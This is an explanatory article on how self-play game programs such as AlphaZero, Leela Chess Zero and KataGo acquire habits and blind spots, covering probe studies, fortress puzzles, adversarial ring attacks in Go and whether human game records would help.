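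The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, shows how much chance can affect a self-taught program. Both sides advance their king's pawn and bring out a knight, and White then attacks Black's knight with a bishop. Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight, and a pawn move to a6, which challenges the bishop. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices:

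| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| B | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| C | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| D | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, played it at the highest level. Two of the four runs came to prefer the Berlin early in training, while the other two settled just as firmly on the traditional move. Under current opening theory the two replies are about equal, so neither preference is an error, but each is a strong habit that a program acquired by chance, without copying anyone. An observer who had seen only run B might easily have concluded that the Berlin was better and that self-play had avoided a human prejudice.

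### Human concepts inside the network

AlphaZero might play humanlike moves for different reasons than humans do. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of their study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also looked for human chess concepts inside the network.

They expressed each concept as a quantity that a computer can calculate from a position. Some came from Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, a score for how freely the pieces can move. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They then fed positions from human games to AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations z in each layer, 16,384 numbers per layer. For every concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe:

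estimate of the concept = w · z + b

McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero, then tested the formula on 30,000 other positions. They scored most concepts with r², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. A high score means the layer holds the concept in a form that is easy to read off.

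Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or an untrained network, and remained so until about training step 32,000. Scores then rose quickly, at about the time AlphaZero took up the standard openings. From step 64,000, the probes reproduced Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without search.

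AlphaZero learned chess concepts in an order similar to a human beginner's. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its evaluation of a position from a few human concepts. Material, the pieces each side has, began to matter at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks. Kramnik saw much the same development when he assessed games between successive versions of the network, before he had seen any of these measurements.

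AlphaZero ended up judging positions somewhat differently from Stockfish. As it became stronger, its representation of threats grew more like Stockfish's and then less. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance also became harder to read from the later layers. The network may have started judging threats and material differently, or it may have stored them in a form that a linear formula can't pick up. The probes also did badly at every stage on some concepts, many of them about pawns, perhaps because the penalty makes it hard to read a concept that is spread over many pieces.

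As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a successful probe shows that the network contains information correlated with a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The method also finds only concepts that people have already defined. Its results are good evidence that AlphaZero rediscovered human knowledge, but researchers can learn little from them about what else AlphaZero knows.

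### Giving up a piece for the long term

Chess beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, and that they should not give pieces away. Stronger players sometimes sacrifice a piece, often to force checkmate or win the material back within a few moves. AlphaZero also made sacrifices whose benefits could take much longer to appear.

In one game from the 2017 match, AlphaZero, playing White, was already a pawn down when Stockfish attacked its knight on the edge of the board. On move 19 AlphaZero brought a rook to the centre and let Stockfish's king take the knight. The sacrifice didn't force checkmate or win back material immediately, but AlphaZero's remaining pieces took up active positions while one of Black's rooks and a knight stayed on their starting squares for many moves. AlphaZero recovered the material on move 39, when a series of exchanges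 won a rook, and went on to win the game.

It is one of ten games that Silver and colleagues chose to publish, so it shows what AlphaZero could do but not how often it did it. Kramnik's assessment of the training games gives a better idea of where the habit came from. He noticed that the version from step 64,000 made long-term sacrifices that the version from step 32,000 underestimated. By step 128,000, the program could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra material. The step 64,000 version had therefore overestimated some of its attacks, and self-play corrected this because the opponent learned to defend against them.

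*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) notes that professional chess players changed their style after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. Go professionals had also adopted habits from programs.

### Can grandmasters learn what AlphaZero knows?

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, they did not start from a list of human concepts. Their journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method.

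They defined a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. From AlphaZero's search, they took the line of moves it preferred and compared it with a line it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one. Such a direction measures something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

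Many of these directions could be useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another network learned to play the relevant positions faster after seeing examples of it. They also compared activations from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that AlphaZero's activations accounted for better.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to its back row to regroup on the other side of the board. The manoeuvre is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but AlphaZero found no other way to keep its advantage. Other examples include sacrificing a queen for long-term advantage and advancing the pawns at the edges of the board.

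Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the whole study. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. The comparison also depends on the two sets of puzzles being equally hard, and an answer counted as correct when the player chose AlphaZero's move. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write only that the results "suggest an improvement".

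They suspect that people learn early on to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. For example, a human player attacking a weak king looks for ways to continue the attack. If they are right, the human convention that AlphaZero dropped was mainly a set of assumptions about when to consider particular moves.

### Positions that AlphaZero misjudges

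AlphaZero's errors are easiest to see in positions that people designed to confuse computers. In a fortress, one side has far fewer pieces but has arranged them so that the opponent can't break through. The game is a draw, although the piece count suggests an easy win. A person can see that the defense will hold, but a program that searches ahead finds only more moves in which nothing goes wrong for the stronger side.

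Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind and named the set after the physicist Roger Penrose, who had published a famous example. In that position, White can draw by moving the king to a neighbouring light square, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's network gave all legal moves about the same probability and predicted a win for White. The search then overcorrected and predicted a loss.

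AlphaZero solved about 4% of the Penrose set with a million simulations per position. On a smaller set of hard puzzles that take several moves to solve, it managed about 12%. Zahavy and colleagues then trained AlphaZero again and let some of its games against itself start from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions:

| Training | Multi-step puzzles solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
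| Ordinary self-play | 12% | 4% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 76% | 96% |
| The same, with more exploration | 94% | 96% |

These results closely match David Wu's experience with the hardest problem in Go. AlphaZero's network and learning method could handle the positions once it practised them, but its ordinary games had not reached them. The chess result is stronger evidence that lack of practice caused the blind spots, because Zahavy and colleagues had a comparison group and Wu did not.

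Practice on Penrose positions helped AlphaZero less when the test positions differed more from those it had practised on. When it practised on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest. When it practised on one Penrose position and was tested on another that differed more, it solved only 12%. KataGo likewise learned to resist particular rings without learning the general rule.

Leela Chess Zero, the open program modelled on AlphaZero, has similar trouble. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who collected fortresses and altered them by adding or removing pieces. Even the best Leela network failed to solve all of them after a million simulations. In many cases it did not explore the right move enough, and in others it chose the right move but still misjudged the position.

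### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that a single program settles on one style of play and has that style's weaknesses, so they trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that play differently. All ten share one network, which receives an extra input indicating which of the ten is to move. Together they played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

Player 0 tried only to win. The other nine also received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates:

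bonus = (1 − (D / L)³) · φ · (ψ − ψ′)

In this formula, φ records where the pieces stand after a move, ψ is the player's average piece placement, and ψ′ is that of its most similar teammate. D is the distance between the two averages, and L is a target distance that the researchers set. While D is smaller than L, the player gets a bonus for placing its pieces less like its teammate does. The bonus disappears when D reaches L and turns negative beyond that, which stops players from choosing bad moves just to be different.

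The players developed different styles. Some castled earlier than others, moving the king to safety behind its pawns. The players also preferred different moves in well-known openings, and grandmasters had played all of those moves too.

On most of the five puzzle collections tested, player 0 alone did at least as well as ordinary AlphaZero. When the whole team suggested moves and the most promising one was chosen, the team solved about 9% more than player 0 on a set of 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts had gathered. On the other four sets, the difference was less than 2% with the largest search. Often, some player had found the solution but the selection rule picked another player's move. The team also solved two notoriously difficult Penrose positions.

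The team was about 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues started the games from 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage, to avoid too many draws. They chose the player for each opening by its results in other games from that opening. The gain shows that the players had different strengths, but it may not apply to games from the normal starting position.

Variety can also arise by chance. Several ordinary AlphaZeros that differed only in their random seed together solved more puzzles than one did, just as different seeds had led to different replies in the Ruy Lopez. But training several programs takes several times as much computation as training one.

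Zahavy and colleagues trained with PSRO, a population method also proposed for KataGo's blind spots. On the chess puzzles, it worked no better than plain self-play. They think this may be because chess has few rock-paper-scissors cycles. Their bonus for placing pieces differently is a more direct way to reach unusual positions.

### Contradictory evaluations in Leela Chess Zero

Nobody can work out the correct value of most chess positions, but a program that gives different values to two equivalent positions must be wrong about at least one of them. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to test Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per position, enough for superhuman play.

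Four changes to a position should leave its value the same. Without pawns or castling, the rules are the same in every direction on the board, so the program should give a rotated or mirrored board the same value. Swapping the roles of White and Black should not change the value for the player whose turn it is. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. And if the program's recommended move is the best one, the value should stay about the same after it.

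The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's two values differed by more than a given amount, on its scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

| Change | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Make the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Make the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
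| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela is consistent nearly all the time, but some of the exceptions are extreme. Rotating or mirroring one position changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that allowed White to force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

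The boards without pawns produced the most contradictions. Fluri and colleagues generated these positions artificially, and such positions seldom occur in real games. The positions for the other tests came from a database of games. This fits the idea that self-play leaves errors where the program has little practice, although the four tests differ in other ways too.

More search helped, but slowly. Using eight times as many simulations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting failures to a tenth would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

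Fluri and colleagues searched for errors with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions the program handles worst and alters them slightly. Against Leela with 1,600 simulations, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The attacks on KataGo also came from a deliberate search for errors, but a Go adversary has to reach the bad position by making legal moves against a resisting opponent, while the genetic algorithm could place the pieces anywhere.

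Fluri and colleagues found simple evaluation blunders in Stockfish as well. Contradictions of this kind are therefore not peculiar to programs like AlphaZero.

### What would it take to beat a chess program?

Neither Fluri and colleagues nor Zahavy and colleagues trained an adversary to win games from the normal starting position, so their results don't show whether a chess program could have a weakness as damaging as KataGo's.

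Human players have tried to exploit chess programs for decades. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading program, in 2008. He kept the position closed, offered sacrifices and waited until Rybka overreached. More recently, he drew against a program called Mittens with similar tactics. Such successes have become rarer as programs have improved, and Rybka did not learn by self-play.

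Draws are one reason to expect chess programs to be harder to exploit than Go programs. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess ends in a draw. If so, an opponent who draws every game has not exploited the program by the definition used for KataGo. A program that misjudges a fortress usually just draws a game it had evaluated as winning. To make it lose, an opponent must also get it to take risks, as Nakamura did with Rybka. In Go with a komi of 7.5 points, draws are impossible, and a player who loses a large ring of stones usually loses the game.

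Search may also protect a chess program better than a Go program. Chess games are much shorter, the board has 64 squares instead of 361 points, and checks and captures often leave few sensible replies, so the search can more easily follow a dangerous line to its end. The smaller board also helps the network, because information can cross it in only seven steps between neighbouring squares. Chess pieces never form groups with shared liberties, so KataGo's mistake about rings has no direct counterpart in chess.

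AlphaZero failed on nearly all the Penrose positions even with a million simulations, so search doesn't remove every blind spot. Those positions are hard to reach from the start of a game, which may protect the program in practice, though the rings that beat KataGo were also very rare until an adversary learned to build them.

Training time also matters. The cyclic-adversary rarely beat KataGo when KataGo used a large search until late in the adversary's training, so a shorter attempt would have made KataGo look safe. Leela Chess Zero is open source, so researchers could freeze one of its networks and train an adversary against it in a comparable experiment. They would have to decide how to reward draws, because an adversary that gets partial credit for a draw might learn to build fortresses and never try to win.

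## Would human game records have prevented the blind spots?

Human game records would probably not have prevented KataGo's blind spots, though they might have made some smaller. KataGo trained without human games, but that may not be why it misjudges rings. Nobody appears to have tested this by training the same program with and without human games and then attacking both versions. The best available evidence comes from networks trained only on human games, and from programs that started with human games and continued with self-play.

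### How human games could have helped

People easily see the danger to a ring, and as Tseng and colleagues note, it is easy to tell novices how to defend.

Human games could pass this knowledge on through their results. In self-play, both sides overlook the capture of a doomed ring, and the ring's owner usually wins. A human opponent would usually capture it, so the record would show a loss. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a shared error, that KataGo finds the capture in 1% of its own games and therefore learns a value of 0.98 for the owner. If people always find the capture, and a share *m* of the examples comes from human games, the network learns

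value = 0.98 · (1 − m) − m = 0.98 − 1.98m

The correct value is −1. Human games would have to supply about half the examples just to bring the value down to 0. If rings were equally common in both kinds of game, adding a million human games to KataGo's 56.6 million would make *m* about 0.017 and lower the value only to 0.95.

A few human games could have a larger indirect effect. Training on human moves would raise the probability the network gives the capture. The search would then try it more often, more self-play games would end with a captured ring, and the program would start to correct itself. KataGo's later training shows that a small amount of relevant data can have this effect. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in many of KataGo's evaluations within two months, after the project began playing a few tenths of a percent of its games from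 ring positions.

### AlphaStar's human games

DeepMind combined human games with a varied set of opponents in AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar first learned to imitate a public collection of human games. Its network also received a summary of a strategy from human data, such as the order in which to construct buildings, so human strategies could keep influencing its play after the imitation stage.

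AlphaStar then trained in a league of programs, including exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the others. All the programs that started the league had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019). AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

AlphaStar's developers called their use of human data "critical in achieving good performance with reinforcement learning". When they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, the version without human data had a far lower Elo rating. But that rating measures average strength. The developers measured exploitability in a separate comparison, where they changed the members of the league but kept the human data. The results are good evidence that human games made AlphaStar stronger and that exploiters made it harder to exploit, but they don't show that human games alone would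 protect a program from exploitation.

Human games also matter more in StarCraft than in Go, because a program that starts with random actions may take extremely long to find a workable StarCraft strategy, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned the basics of Go within a day. Human strategies can only prepare a program for opponents who play like people. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring attack before 2022, so a league of programs following earlier human strategies might never have produced it.

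### What human games contain

Rings are rare in human games too. Wu estimates that a large ring in real danger comes up naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, he says, a notable case occurs only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. These figures are his impression rather than a count, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, published by CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, also describes such positions as rare in human games.

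Wu's first defence started 0.08% of KataGo's games from ring positions and took effect slowly. If Wu's estimate is right, even a program trained entirely on human games would meet endangered rings at no more than about that rate. If human games made up a tenth of the training data, they would supply rings at less than an eighth of that rate.

Good play also keeps the most instructive positions out of the records. A player who sees the danger saves the ring early, so the game never shows how it would have been captured. If the ring does die, its owner may resign before the opponent captures it, which leaves a record with the correct result but without the moves that complete the capture. Games between weaker players may contain more captured rings, but imitating them would also teach a program many bad moves.

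Human games would have affected KataGo's other weaknesses differently:

- **Passing too early.** Human games could have made this worse, since people normally pass while dead stones are still on the board.
- **Giving away two stones.** Human games would probably have helped little. KataGo's developer estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so a collection of games would hardly ever show why the gift is a mistake.
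- **The Flying Dagger.** Human games could well have helped, since strong players know this joseki and play it.

### Networks that learned only from people

The most direct evidence comes from the convolutional and mixed networks of Ju and colleagues, which learned from a million human games played on the online server Tygem. The players ranked from 7 to 9 dan, so they were strong enough to see the danger to a ring of stones.

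Ju and colleagues took 24 games between the cyclic-adversary and KataGo and let their networks take over from positions with a ring already on the board. To win, a network had to recognise the danger and find the right sequence of moves. The adversary plays with some randomness, so each network played 720 games, 30 from each position. The attack probabilities given earlier are the shares of these games that each network lost, about 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one, give or take roughly three percentage points.

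The adversary had trained against KataGo, so these figures may understate how vulnerable the networks are. A Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noted that the adversary memorises sequences that work against its usual victim. Even in winning positions, it often makes mistakes that KataGo is unlikely to punish. Another program with the same blind spot may escape by luck because it plays different moves. An adversary trained against the networks of Ju and colleagues would probably win more often.

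The networks were also much weaker than today's KataGo. The convolutional one won 53.6% of its games against four early KataGo networks of the same depth, with five seconds per move. It may have lost some of the ring games because it was a weaker player overall. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on human games would let an opponent build the ring.

Ladders, which are common in human games, provide a second test. Ju and colleagues found about 1.8 million of them in the Tygem collection, nearly two per game. They froze each trained network and added a small component that learned to predict, from the network's activations, whether the threatened stones could escape. For the convolutional network, the component was right on 59% of the ladders it had not trained on. Half of the ladders ended in escape, so guessing would have scored 50%, although the test also counted uncertain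 answers as wrong. The network may have stored some information in a form that the component couldn't read. Still, training on a million games by strong players had not enabled it to judge ladders reliably, even though those games contained far more ladders than rings.

Ju and colleagues did not train a matching network on self-play games. The team behind the ring attack ran a similar experiment, training convolutional networks on old KataGo self-play games. These networks had larger pattern detectors, which combine information from a wider area, but they misjudged rings as badly as before. A network can therefore have this blind spot whether it learns from human games or from a program's games. The two experiments had different designs, so their results don't establish which kind of game leaves the larger error.

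Another test could use KataGo's own human-trained network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes this network, which dates from July 2024 and predicts the moves of players of all ranks and periods. Users can set it to imitate a particular rank or the professionals of a particular year. Researchers could give it positions in which a ring is in danger and check whether it predicts that strong players would save the ring. If it does, human games contain enough information for a network to learn the defence, at least in those positions. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

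### Programs that started with human games

Programs that trained without human games share KataGo's error. Wu checked Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and all three badly misjudged the ring positions he tried. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that ring attacks also beat two Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy. If both had learned from human games, their losses would be strong evidence that human records don't prevent the blind spot, but it is unclear how much human data went into the versions that lost.

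AlphaGo Lee was first trained on human games, but it still lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. On move 78, Lee placed a stone between two of the program's stones in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. At that point, its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. DeepMind later said that the program had estimated the chance of a person playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000.

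Human games may even have contributed to this failure. A network that learns to predict human moves gives a low probability to moves that people seldom play, so the search spends little time on them. But AlphaGo Lee had also trained by self-play, so it is unclear from the game which stage of training was responsible. It took one of the world's best players to find move 78, so this failure also differs in kind from KataGo's, which involved rings of stones that a novice can save.

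### Human records and human judgment

The repairs that helped KataGo came from people who recognised a particular flaw and chose positions to correct it. Ordinary game records would not have had the same effect. For the ring attack, Wu spent several hours adding sets of similar positions in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or different kinds of eyes.

Some of these eyes looked false. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. On a ring, an eye that looks false may be real, because those stones are also connected around the rest of the ring. A network that compares such positions has to learn which detail decides the result, but human game records would seldom contain two positions that differ only in that detail.

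A game record leaves out the reasons for a move. If a player connects a ring of stones to save it, the move may look like any other connection, and the network can learn to predict it without learning to recognise the danger. A person who knows the reason for the move can write many examples where that reason matters.

Human judgment had its own limits, since even Wang and colleagues did not know about the ring weakness until their adversary had found it.

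### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of human games, researchers could train three versions of KataGo with the same network design, inputs and total computing:

1. The first starts from random weights and uses only self-play.
2. The second imitates human games and then switches to self-play.
3. The third keeps human games in its training data throughout.

The third version matters because long self-play could erase what the second had learned from people. The human games should date from before 2017, because later players copied moves from programs, and some have used the ring attack since its discovery.

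Each version would then face a new adversary trained from random weights with the same amount of compute. The existing cyclic-adversary would not be a fair test, because it trained against a self-play program. Researchers would also have to set each version's number of visits so that all three are equally strong in ordinary games. Otherwise, a version might resist the attack only because it is stronger overall.

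The experiment would require a lot of computation but would be feasible. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after about 513 GPU-days of training, and training the original cyclic adversary took 2,223. At those rates, three versions and three adversaries would need about 8,200 GPU-days, roughly half of what Wang and colleagues estimate for training the KataGo network they attacked. Repeating the training with different random seeds would double that figure, but it would help identify differences that arise by chance, like AlphaZero's preferences in the Ruy Lopez.

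Researchers could run a smaller test by training the convolutional network design of Ju and colleagues on a million self-play games, then having it play the same 720 games against the adversary. This would compare human and self-play data directly, but it would not show what happens when a program combines them.

### When a program has to cooperate with people

In Go and chess, the rules determine exactly who has won, and a program that plays perfectly does not need to know how people play. Human games can help a program find good moves, but unlike in some other games, it can also find them without human help.

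In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need each other's support to make progress. A program that trains only with copies of itself can develop conventions that human players don't follow. Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta reported in 2022 that self-play alone is not enough for games that involve cooperation with people. They trained a program, Diplodocus, by self-play but penalized it for straying too far from a model of human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it ranked first and third. The human data, including examples of poor habits, was useful because it helped Diplodocus predict what its partners and rivals would do.
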